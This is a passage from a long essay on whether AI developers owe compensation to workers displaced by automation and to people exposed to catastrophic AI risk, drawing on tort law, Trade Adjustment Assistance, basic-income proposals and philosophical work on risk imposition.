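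In the same volume, according to Chapman's introduction, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied to Goodin that compensation also meets basic needs and promotes people's autonomy, and the lawyer Saul Levmore replied that liability discourages harmful behaviour. The disagreement between Goodin and Coleman matters more for displaced workers. Goodin counts as compensation the payments made to people who lost jobs when governments opened up trade or deregulated airlines. Coleman would say that such payments, however worthwhile, are not corrective justice unless someone wronged the workers.

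This disagreement is partly about the word "compensation". If the clerk loses $15,000 and the government pays her $15,000 because of it, the payment makes up for her loss on either view. The disagreement matters in practice when someone proposes that the software's developer should pay, because the clerk's reasonable expectation is a reason to pay her but doesn't determine who should do so.

### Five tests for a payment

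These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any payment. *Social insurance* is a useful third category alongside compensation and redistribution. It is a public scheme in which people pool the cost of listed misfortunes, such as unemployment or injury at work, and the pool pays whoever suffers one.

| Test | Compensation | Social insurance | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the claim? | The person who suffered the loss | Any member who suffers a listed misfortune | People with too little, or everyone |
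| On what ground? | Someone caused the loss wrongfully, or it upset a reasonable expectation | The members share the risk | The overall division is unfair |
| How much? | The whole loss | Usually part of the loss, up to a limit | Whatever makes the division fairer |
| When does it fall due? | When the loss happens | When the misfortune happens, usually for a limited time | For as long as the division is unfair |
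| Who must pay? | Whoever is responsible, if anyone is | The members or the taxpayers | People with more |

The tests can give mixed results for a single payment, and some are more revealing than others. Who pays is the least revealing, because someone else can settle a debt of compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) notes that drivers' insurers do this routinely, whereas nobody can serve a friend's prison sentence. The amount is a better guide. If the clerk's new job paid $30,000 less than her old one instead of $15,000 less, wage insurance of the sort Anthropic proposes would pay her more, but a basic income would pay her the same. Unemployment benefit also varies with lost earnings, however, so telling compensation from social insurance usually depends on the ground for the payment.

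At the chemical works, the severance pay is close to compensation for the lost jobs. The owners pay the people they dismissed, at the time of the dismissal and because of it. The amount only crudely matches each worker's loss, since a packer who starts a better job on Monday gets the same $50,000 as a 60-year-old packer who never works again.

The $1,000 cheques look like redistribution, except that the owners pay them instead of the better-off residents. Everyone gets the same amount, whatever they lost. Now suppose one of the works' lorries demolishes the retired teacher's garden wall, and rebuilding it costs exactly $1,000. The owners can't tell her that she already has their cheque. They would have sent it if the wall were still standing. (The explosives are a harder case, because nothing has happened to her yet.)

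### Why losing to a competitor is usually no wrong

Displaced workers can easily show that they have lost something. It is much harder for them to show that anyone wronged them. The argument against them runs as follows:

1. A person owes corrective compensation only for a loss that he wrongfully caused.
2. A loss is wrongful only if it violates something the loser had a right to.
3. Nobody has a right that employers or customers go on buying her work when they can get it elsewhere on better terms, unless they have promised to or the rival has used fraud, treachery or force.
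4. AI displaces workers by offering employers the same work on better terms, usually without any of these.
5. So, in the usual case, nobody owes displaced workers corrective compensation.

The third premise comes, with small additions, from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859) he observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. He added that society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared this, because people do better overall when they can pursue their aims without worrying about such effects. Tort law, which covers private wrongs such as negligence, likewise gives the losers no claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of losing at tennis, which may hurt but gives nobody grounds to sue.

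Economists have another reason to treat competition differently from pollution. Imagine a translator who earns $50,000 a year by translating 500,000 words at 10 cents each. If AI translation forces her to drop her price to 6 cents and she keeps all her clients, she earns $30,000. Because the harm reaches her only through the market price, the $20,000 she loses is saved by her clients. If a factory's soot ruined $20,000 worth of washing at a laundry, nobody would be $20,000 better off. Avoiding waste is therefore a reason to make the factory pay, but not the translator's rivals.

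The translator couldn't have bought insurance against the collapse of her occupation, so she bears a large loss alone while thousands of clients each save a little. Someone who loses 40% of her income may lose her home, and no client gains anything comparable. That is a good reason to share the risk, but it doesn't show that the software company wronged her.

People sometimes owe compensation even when they acted permissibly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who breaks into a cabin to save his own life. Loren Lomasky, in Chapman's volume, argues that the backpacker was justified and must still compensate the owner. So a developer can't show that it owes displaced workers nothing just by saying that automation is allowed or benefits society. But the backpacker used the cabin owner's property, while the clerk never owned her employer's future need for clerks. Her job was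 an arrangement that either she or her employer could end.

Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, objects in *Beyond Redistribution* to the idea that automation simply happens. She points out that executives chose to install self-checkout machines, which shifted work from paid staff to customers. She is right, and this is why displacement isn't like Coleman's hurricane. But a baker who chooses to open a cheaper shop across the road doesn't wrong the baker who loses customers. Several parties also contribute to the choice to automate. The insurer decided to replace the clerk, the developer sold it the technology, and policyholders wanted lower premiums.

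In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued that governments should help labourers who lose their work to machinery. He expected labourers to benefit from the machines eventually, but he still thought governments were obliged to relieve the harm to those living through the change, and to slow the change if it became too fast. He thought legislators had few concerns more legitimate than the people sacrificed to the gains of others. He put this duty on governments, not on the owners of the machines, which is consistent with denying that the owners did anything wrong.

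### Expectations, speed and training data

Goodin's theory gives the clerk a better case. She trained for her work and took out a mortgage because of it, reasonably expecting that insurers would still want clerks in ten years. Goodin would protect such expectations if people had good reason to hold them. He thinks it makes sense to guarantee bank deposits but not share portfolios, because nobody has good grounds to expect high business profits over the long run. A job is somewhere in between, because people know that firms close and employers dismiss staff, but few expect their whole occupation to shrink within five years.

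Displaced workers have a weaker claim to compensation if they had warning. Someone who began training as a translator in 2010 could hardly have foreseen today's language models, whereas someone who began in 2026 had plenty of notice. But even the 2010 translator's expectation doesn't establish who owes them compensation. Goodin admits that societies have often failed to compensate people who deserved it because they couldn't work out who should pay. He expects the next step to be extending insurance to disease and economic dislocation, so his argument supports a public scheme more than making the developer pay.

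The speed and breadth of AI raise a different problem for Mill's rule. The rule is tolerable because people who lose one contest can usually enter another, and because they benefit as customers when other people lose theirs. If AI took over most office work in a few years, the clerk would be looking for a new career at the same time as bookkeepers, paralegals and translators, and she would have little income to spend on cheaper services. Leaving her to bear the loss would no longer serve the general interest that Mill relied on.

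With US unemployment at 4%, AI has not yet caused job losses on a large scale. If it does, the scale of the losses still won't turn ordinary competition into a wrong by any particular company, since each developer could truthfully say that it had only sold a better product. But such losses would weaken the case for the rules everyone competes under, and people who keep gaining from those rules would have a much stronger duty to support those who keep losing.

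The objection most likely to produce real compensation is about training data, because workers may have owned some of it. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing. If a model was trained partly on the translator's own translations and her clients then switched to it, she has more grounds for complaint than if she had lost them to a competitor who hadn't used her work. The developer may also have used her translations without permission.

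The debt this creates is still for using the work without paying, not for displacement. A novelist whose books went into the same model has the same complaint even if they are selling better than ever, and a displaced warehouse packer who never published anything has none. Suppose a fair licence for the translator's pages would have cost $500. If the developer took anything from her, it was worth $500. The developer can't easily owe her the $20,000 a year in lost earnings on the same ground, because the model would have learned to translate from millions of other pages without hers. An employee may have no claim, since her employer usually owns what she writes at work.

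In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. No author had to show that AI had cost her any income. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under US copyright law. Sanders's claim that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity is broader than anything in that case, and it supports redistribution, with a share for everyone.

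### Gains that could pay for the losses

Politicians and developers often say that AI will make society rich enough to look after anyone who loses out. Economists have a formal version of this claim. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them.

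If an insurer replaces 100 clerks who earn $60,000 each with software that costs $1 million a year to run, it saves $6 million a year in wages and gains $5 million. If all the clerks find new jobs at $45,000, they lose a total of $1.5 million a year. The insurer could make up that loss and still keep $3.5 million, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the insurer pays the clerks nothing.

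If none of the clerks ever worked again, they would lose $6 million a year, more than the insurer gains, and the change would fail the test unless the clerks' free time or lower premiums for customers made up the difference. So the result depends on the size of the losses but not on who bears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning in the economics of accidents, where an activity that brings one person $100 and costs another $90 is worth doing, regardless of who benefits and who is injured.

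The stricter Pareto standard accepts a change only if nobody ends up worse off. Almost no useful change would pass unless the winners actually compensated the losers. Defenders of Kaldor-Hicks reply that most people will gain enough from other changes to come out ahead over a lifetime, and that governments can address inequality through taxes instead of compensating for each change. That is reasonable when losses are small and scattered. But a clerk who loses her career at 50 may not gain enough from later changes to make up for it, and the tax system helps her only if legislators actually use it to reduce inequality.

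Passing the test therefore doesn't create a debt. But winners who could pay in full and still come out ahead can't refuse on the grounds that paying would wipe out the benefits of the change.

### Paying workers who lose to trade

The United States has tried to pay some of the people harmed by a lawful policy. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It usually renewed and expanded the programme alongside laws that cut tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, so TAA was partly a way to get those laws passed. By 2022 more than five million workers had taken part and the programme cost about $700 million a year, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trade Adjustment Assistance might be going away* (2022).

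Workers qualified as groups. The workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether rising imports or a move of production abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Trade didn't have to be the biggest cause. Members of an approved group could get retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The NBER, a US network of economic researchers, explains that workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead get wage insurance, which covered up to half the difference in pay for up to two years. On those terms, the clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would get at most $7,500 a year.

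It is hard to tell whether such a programme helps, because the workers it approves may differ from those it turns away. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing workers whose petitions went, more or less by chance, to investigators who differed in leniency. Workers whose petitions reached a lenient investigator were more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Hyman found that approval raised workers' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, a figure that the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026) also uses. Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, so the gain took time to appear, and the yearly advantage had faded by the end of the decade.

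Wage insurance also seems to work. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones who didn't. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the longer run, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

These are good results for a government programme, but they aren't full repayment. If the clerk's $15,000 pay cut lasted ten years, she would lose $150,000, three times the average gain that Hyman found. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says that unemployment insurance and retraining often don't fully compensate people who have lost their livelihoods. It also cites research linking job loss to higher death rates and to less education for workers' children, and wage insurance makes up for neither.

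On the five tests, TAA is closest to social insurance, which is also what Hyman calls it. It resembles compensation because it pays specific people after a specific kind of loss, and part of the money depends on the size of that loss. But taxpayers fund it instead of importers, and workers can qualify without anyone having wronged them.

TAA's recent history makes it look even less like the payment of a debt, since any compensation the country owed workers would still be owed after TAA expired. The programme began to shut down on July 1, 2022. People already receiving benefits could keep them, but new groups of workers can no longer join, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Workers who lost their jobs to imports that August got nothing from the programme, though they had suffered the same loss as workers laid off a year earlier. The U.S. Department of Labor requested $28.8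 million for 2027, down from $50.3 million in 2026, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance* budget document. Sánchez's bill to revive the programme went to a House committee in March 2026 with only Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no action after that.

Several researchers want to adapt the model to AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for "Automation Adjustment Assistance", which could start at about $700 million a year and might later draw on taxes on the AI revenues of very large firms. The starting budget works out to about $4,900 for each job cut that US employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That would pay for a short course, but it is far less than most of those workers stand to lose.

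Deciding who qualifies would also be harder under an AI version. Customs agencies record imports, but there is no comparable record when an insurer stops replacing clerks who retire.

### How well a basic income fits

A UBI avoids that problem because recipients don't have to prove that software took their jobs. The money reaches jobless graduates and underpaid translators as well as dismissed clerks, and it doesn't have to wait for an investigation. This is a serious advantage for people whose losses are real but impossible to document.

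A universal payment is poorly targeted as compensation for job losses, though, while displacement is rare. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 267 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion. If each job cut blamed on AI in 2026 displaced one worker, those workers would receive about 50 cents of every $1,000 spent. Even if ten times as many workers were displaced, they would receive only about $5 of every $1,000.

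The gross cost exaggerates how much of this money is wasted on people who lost nothing, because a surgeon who receives $12,000 and pays $20,000 more in tax has not gained from the scheme. But a flat payment also falls furthest short for the people who lost the most, and taxes don't fix that. Liu notes that Altman's 2021 plan was projected to pay only $13,500 a year after ten years. That would replace 45% of the income of a cashier who used to earn $30,000, less than a quarter of the clerk's, and 9% of the income of an architect on $150,000. People can reasonably question whether the architect should get more, but full compensation would require it.

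Liu's deeper worry is that if the state promises to support everyone whom automation displaces, firms can automate without considering what happens to their workers, and they keep control of the technology while the public pays. This is Levmore's point about incentives, applied to automation. The objection is weaker against a UBI funded by taxes on AI companies, but unless the tax distinguished between them, a firm that retrained all its clerks would pay the same as one that dismissed them.

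A UBI works better as compensation for displaced workers as more people lose their jobs. If AI took the jobs of 80 million people, half the US workforce, about $300 of every $1,000 spent on it would go to them, and investigating each case would be hopeless. But by then the payment would have less to do with compensation. A child born in 2030 who grows up to find no paid work has no former salary to restore. Goodin discusses a similar case, disability benefits for people born with a disability, which can't return anyone to an earlier position. He thinks concern for people's ability to plan their lives still supports these benefits, because people who lack basic resources struggle to plan at all. This is a strong argument for a UBI in a world with little work, but it supports the UBI as redistribution.

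### What the displacement debt consists of

Only a small part of what displaced workers are owed is compensation in Coleman's sense. An employer owes the severance it promised. If managers told the clerks that writing down their methods would protect their jobs, while planning to use the notes to train the software that replaced them, the clerks have a claim against the employer. That is the sort of treachery Mill excluded. A developer that used someone's work unlawfully owes that person compensation. These debts are owed to particular people, so a general payment to the public wouldn't settle them.

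Most of what displaced workers can reasonably claim today is better understood as social insurance. They lost their jobs under a rule of open competition that benefits nearly everyone, they often had good reason to rely on those jobs lasting, and no private insurer would have covered the loss. Payments should therefore depend on what each person lost, at least for the first few years, and the public should fund them. AI companies can fairly bear a large share through taxes because they are among the biggest winners, but these taxes would not be damages for wrongdoing. Anyone who thinks workers accept the risk of displacement when they take a job will find this claim weaker. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also shows how easily legislators can drop this kind of support.

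Redistribution becomes more important the longer displacement lasts and the further it spreads. A displaced 50-year-old clerk can measure her loss against her former salary, while her grandchildren may only be able to ask whether their share of a rich economy is fair. OpenAI's wealth fund and most versions of a UBI address the grandchildren's question, but even a generous scheme of this kind could pay the clerk much less than she lost.

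## Whether exposing people to a catastrophic risk creates a debt before any harm

A clerk displaced by AI can work out what she lost by comparing her old salary with her new one. A retired teacher who lives beside an explosives store has no such loss to measure, because the store has never exploded and she is in good health. If the owners owe her something for the danger, they owe it for an explosion that hasn't happened and probably never will.

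*Risk imposition* means exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not agree to. Philosophers call a risk that never results in harm a *pure risk*, a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986). They disagree about what the person who created the risk owes. Some think he owes nothing unless he hurts someone. Others think he owes something from the moment of exposure. Still others think he should never have created the risk without asking, and that offering money does not address that wrong.

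Three cases help to test these views:

- A sober, careful driver goes to work. There is a tiny chance that she will kill a pedestrian on the way.
- A man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger once. It doesn't fire. He leaves, and she never finds out.
- A company does something useful that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth.

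The risk in the last case is much lower than the risks AI developers have estimated for their own work. Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, according to the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025).

### Owing nothing until someone is hurt

American courts mostly hold that exposing someone to a risk creates no debt until it causes harm. Anyone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed her. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) describes how firmly judges insist on proof of harm. A pedestrian can't sue a speeding driver who misses her, even though he acted wrongly. Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter, spent three years working with asbestos because of his employer's negligence. He had no symptoms when he sued over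 his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims.

A recent Colorado case is closer to the teacher's. Edward Smith brought a proposed class action for people living near a Lakewood plant where Terumo, a medical company, sterilises equipment with ethylene oxide, which is known to cause cancer. The Colorado Court of Appeals (2025) held that people in Colorado cannot sue a company merely for raising their risk of future illness. In August 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to review the decision, though one justice would have considered whether the cost of diagnostic tests was enough of an injury.

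The philosophical argument for this rule starts from a standard definition of harm, on which an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The sleeping stranger wakes up as well off as if the man had stayed at home, so he hasn't harmed her. Joseph Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, adds a puzzle for anyone who thinks risk is itself a harm. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of a bad electric shock and another faces a 25% chance of the same shock. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, the risks count as 50 and 25. If both people then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, yet it seems plain that they have suffered equally.

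In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2012), law professor Sheila Scheuerman argues that risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests, and that neither fairness nor the general good justifies making people pay for imposing it.

Bowen thinks that what the man with the revolver did still matters morally, and the police could arrest him for it. The claim is only that he owes the stranger no compensation, since she has no loss for him to make up. The same rule gives a sensible answer for the careful driver, who owes nothing to the hundreds of people she passes safely but a great deal to anyone she carelessly hits.

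The main exception in American law is medical monitoring. Some courts let people who have breathed or drunk something toxic recover the cost of regular tests before they fall ill. When Vermont passed a law allowing such claims in 2022, ten other states and the District of Columbia already allowed them, according to *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. Courts in Delaware, Michigan and New York reject them. The Vermont Supreme Court's *Neddo v. Monsanto Company* (2025) concerned children exposed at school to PCBs, industrial chemicals that had leaked from building materials. Under the Vermont law, claimants must show that their exposure was significantly greater than the general population's, that it came from wrongful conduct, that it makes extra check-ups medically necessary, and that safe and affordable tests exist. If they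 succeed, the company pays for a testing programme that the court supervises.

Nobody could use these rules against an AI developer. Everyone faces the same AI catastrophe, so nobody is more exposed than the general population, and no doctor can screen for it. The principle that a company should pay for early detection of a danger it created applies better to AI, where it would mean funding independent testing and monitoring of the models. That is a form of payment for risk, but the people at risk would receive no money.

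Waiting for harm has a serious defect when the harm could be total. If the driver kills a pedestrian, his family can sue her. If AI kills everyone, there will be no family, no court and no developer. Philosophers have noticed a smaller version of this problem. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a proposal by David McCarthy that people should be liable for imposing risks, and they discuss a case of incurable cancer. Money can't make up for death to someone who is about to die, so if she is to get anything of use to her, she has to get it earlier. For human extinction, a debt that begins only with the harm is a debt that no one will ever pay. (A catastrophe that killed a million people would leave plenty of survivors with claims, though perhaps not a developer able to meet them.)

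### Owing something for the exposure

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. On Bowen's account, her argument is that people want not to be at risk, and it is bad for them when others frustrate that wish. On this view, the stranger has suffered a small harm even though she slept through it.

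Bowen objects that the wish derives from another one. A man who hopes for snow only because he wants to ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. Likewise, the stranger wants not to be at risk only because she wants not to be shot, and nobody shot her. Finkelstein answers the puzzle about the electric shocks by saying that once the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both people end up with 100. But this implies that the same shock made one of them worse off by 50 and the other by 75, which Bowen finds no easier to believe.

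John Oberdiek, also a legal philosopher, bases the harm on autonomy instead. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps on land where someone might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe paths to choose from, and a person needs a decent range of options to run her own life. His account fits the teacher fairly well, since she can't safely sit in the part of her garden nearest the store. It fits the sleeping stranger badly, since he wasn't choosing anything at the time, and Bowen notes that it leaves out babies altogether. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, complained that risk "limits" options only in a metaphorical sense. The account is also hard to apply to AI. A trap makes one path worse than another, but an AI catastrophe would be equally fatal on every path, so the risk threatens all of a person's options without closing off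 any particular one.

Adar and Perry's argument is more promising because it doesn't depend on risk being a harm, an idea they consider highly dubious. They note that in negligence law each driver owes the people around him a duty not to expose them to unreasonable, foreseeable risks. A man who races past a school at 90 miles an hour breaks that duty when he does it, whether or not he hits a child. Because he owed the duty to the children, he has already wronged them, and it is inconsistent to say they have no complaint because he was lucky. Adar and Perry would therefore let people sue over the risk alone. A court could order the dangerous conduct to stop, punish it, strip the offender of his profits, or award damages based on the size of the risk.

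Some courts already do something like the last remedy when they award damages for a lost chance of recovery. If a doctor's negligence cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 10%, and full damages would be $1 million, these courts award 30% of that, or $300,000.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described three ways a society can treat a risky activity in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It can forbid the activity, allow it if those responsible compensate anyone they injure, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. Nozick noticed that people who are paid for being at risk can pool the money and compensate those who are injured.

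*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives an example of why pooling the payments matters. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. If losing an arm calls for $2 million, compensation for the risk alone is $2 per person. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his $2 settles the matter. But if all ten million people put their $2 into a fund, the fund will have $20 million, enough to pay each of the ten victims in full.

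The fund can't compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to draw on it. Paying people for that risk in advance can improve their lives now, but it can't insure them.

Fear is another possible ground for payment. Nozick asked why we don't let people break each other's arms and pay for the damage. One of his answers was that everyone would live in fear, and paying those whose arms were broken wouldn't compensate the others for their fear. Many people are frightened of AI, and that fear is a harm they suffer today, even if pure risk isn't one. But paying for fear would perversely reward developers for keeping quiet about the risks. Amodei has published his worries, and a developer with the same models who published no worries would frighten fewer people and owe them less. People who didn't know about the risk, like the sleeping stranger, would get nothing.

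The best argument for a debt before any harm is that unreasonable exposure wrongs people, even if it doesn't injure or frighten them. This argument is persuasive for the revolver, but the same example shows a problem with calling what the man owes a debt. Suppose he leaves a very generous sum of money on the stranger's bedside table. Few people would say that the two are now even, and nobody would say that he may do the same thing the next night if he pays again.

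### Why money may be the wrong response

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver asks whether to try and jump it. Jumping would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger says no. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and finds that the driver comes out better in one respect, because he asked. (OpenAI released the model the day after the date on Häggström's paper.)

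Neither GPT-5 nor the much stronger models since have caused deaths on that scale. But that is little evidence of whether the companies were entitled to take the chance, just as a man who aims a revolver at someone and pulls the trigger isn't excused because the chamber was empty.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) explains the wrong of imposing risk as *domination*, a term from republican political philosophy for being subject to power that one can't control. The classic example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any moment. The paper applies this idea to Chandler, Arizona, where residents attacked the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. After one car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The paper argues that the company dominated the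 residents because it could decide how much danger they faced as it pleased and with impunity, while they had no practical way to refuse.

If that is the complaint, paying people doesn't resolve it. Google could have sent every household in Chandler a cheque and then doubled the number of cars. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that people may remain dominated after being paid, and that a better remedy would give them a say in the decision and a way to contest it. Nozick had a related worry that if a man crosses someone's boundary and afterwards pays her just enough to make up for it, he keeps all the gains from the exchange. If he had asked first, she could have bargained for a share or refused.

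Domination can't be the whole explanation. Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that it doesn't fit babies or animals well, yet playing Russian roulette on a sleeping baby is at least as bad as playing it on an adult, and an AI catastrophe would kill babies too. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson doubted that people have a right against being put at risk, though she saw the idea's appeal. Someone who shares her doubt can still condemn the man with the revolver, since an act can be wrong without violating anyone's right. But the act might then create no debt, even if it is seriously wrong.

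Consent is harder to arrange for AI than for a taxi. If everyone on Earth had a veto, one person could stop any large project. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who says it is misleading to speak of informed consent when people can't opt out. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be far better than having a few companies decide, as they do now. But an American election wouldn't give anyone in Kenya or Indonesia a vote, and in every country some people would be outvoted and bear the risk anyway.

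People also differ widely in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would tolerate a 2% chance of human extinction from AI, because AI might save us from other dangers. Many people would be horrified by that figure and would not accept a payment that satisfied Aaronson.

### Would this forbid ordinary life?

A rule against putting others at risk without consent or payment would forbid ordinary activities such as driving carefully, lighting a gas stove or throwing a frisbee in a park. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two replies. One is to set a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate rights. The other is to allow the activity but require compensation.

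Requiring every driver to pay every pedestrian would be absurd, and mostly pointless because the payments would nearly cancel out. Hansson's work suggests a better explanation. He holds that people shouldn't have to bear risks that others create, and that an exception is fair only if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic roughly meets this test. The driver endangers other people, they endanger her, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads, including people who rely on ambulances and deliveries. Drivers also don't have unchecked power over pedestrians, because legislators whom the public can vote out set the speed limits. The man with the revolver fails the test because he offers the stranger nothing, and she isn't part of any system from which she gains.

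AI is somewhere in between. Over a billion people use it, and many of them benefit. But a farmer who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk as the chief executive of an AI company, and he can't impose a comparable risk in return. Under Hansson's test, sharing the gains widely enough might make the exchange fair. Maheshwari and Nyholm would also require that the system not involve domination, and sharing the gains wouldn't meet that condition.

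The one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is a problem for thresholds. Each person's risk is less than a hundredth of an average American's chance of dying on the road in a year, so a threshold applied to each person separately would let the company go ahead. But Häggström calculates that, with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, though he warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is controversial.

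Endörfer's theory doesn't solve this either. He favours judging a risky activity by its foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. If the company's activity gave each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 people would foreseeably die, and their deaths would weigh heavily against it. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying together, almost certainly nobody would die, so no death would count as foreseeable. It would be very odd if a risk were easier to justify because it threatened to kill everyone at once. The theory probably gives this result because philosophers designed such theories for risks like those of aircraft and traffic.

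This puzzle doesn't help AI developers much, because it concerns risks that are tiny for each individual, and the estimates for AI are larger than that. A 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 85 times an average American's yearly risk of dying on the road. Any threshold for the ordinary risks of life that is low enough to exclude drunk driving would also exclude a 1% chance of death.

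### Would a worse developer take their place?

Developers have a defence that the man with the revolver lacks. A careful company may believe that if it stopped, a careless one would take the lead and put everyone in greater danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% with the careful company in the lead and 6% without it. By continuing, the company halves the risk and leaves nobody worse off. The defence is that it owes no compensation for the remaining 3%, just as a surgeon who halves a patient's risk of dying doesn't owe her money for the risk that remains.

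The argument is good if the numbers are right, but there are reasons to be wary of it. The surgeon didn't help cause the disease, and she asked the patient first. Several companies also make the same argument about each other, and they can't all be the careful one. Häggström recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later didn't trust OpenAI. The same reasoning brought three more companies into the race, and competition among them may have sped it up.

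Comparing only what happens if one company stops also creates a problem. Suppose three companies are in the race, and the risk would be close to zero if they all stopped. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse, yet together they have exposed everyone to a 3% risk. Bowen discusses a similar but simpler case in which Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have shot her if Ann hadn't. Beth is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, but almost everyone still thinks Ann harmed her.

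The defence could reasonably reduce what the most careful company owes, provided it can show that its presence lowers the risk. Häggström thinks developers should have to prove that their models are safe enough before releasing them, and the same burden of proof seems fair here. But the company's rivals may owe the rest, since the farmer, who never agreed to the risk, faces the full 3% whichever company leads.

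### What a dividend could settle

Suppose developers offer everyone a yearly dividend and say openly that it is in return for the risk.

If developers owe nothing until someone is hurt, a dividend paid before then settles no debt. It is a gift, or perhaps redistribution. People could accept it with a clear conscience and still claim full damages after a smaller catastrophe, and the developers would have no reason to be disappointed.

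If exposure itself creates a debt, a dividend could settle it, but it would have to reach everyone exposed, vary with the danger, and continue for as long as the companies kept creating new risk. No existing proposal meets these conditions. Häggström warns that risks which look acceptable one at a time add up. If each new model had a 2% chance of ending humanity, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A payment for the risk from one model would not cover the risk from the next.

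If the wrong is deciding for other people, no dividend makes the decision acceptable. A dividend could also do harm if developers treated cashing the cheque as consent. A passenger who refuses the taxi driver's money can get out of the car, but someone who refuses an AI dividend is in as much danger as before and has less money. Accepting it therefore shows only that she would rather have the money. Shares with voting rights, as in the Sanders bill, would come closer to what Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend, though only for Americans.

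These views conflict less if we separate the risk people have already faced from the risk still to come. The developers can't go back and ask permission for the models they have released, so money may be the best remedy left for those, but they can still ask before they build new ones. If a driver jumped the bridge without asking and landed safely, his passengers might accept money for it, but they would still expect him to ask at the next bridge and to stop if they said no.

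## How much a payment for the risk would have to be

If AI developers owe people for having already exposed them to catastrophic risk, and money can settle that debt, someone has to set the amount. Governments already price small chances of death when they decide whether a crash barrier or a food safety rule is worth its cost. Their method gives a usable figure for a small AI risk, but for risks as large as some developers have estimated, there may be no payment large enough.

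### The price of a small chance of death

The *value of a statistical life* is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would pay $5 million in total. On average the risk would have killed one of them, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

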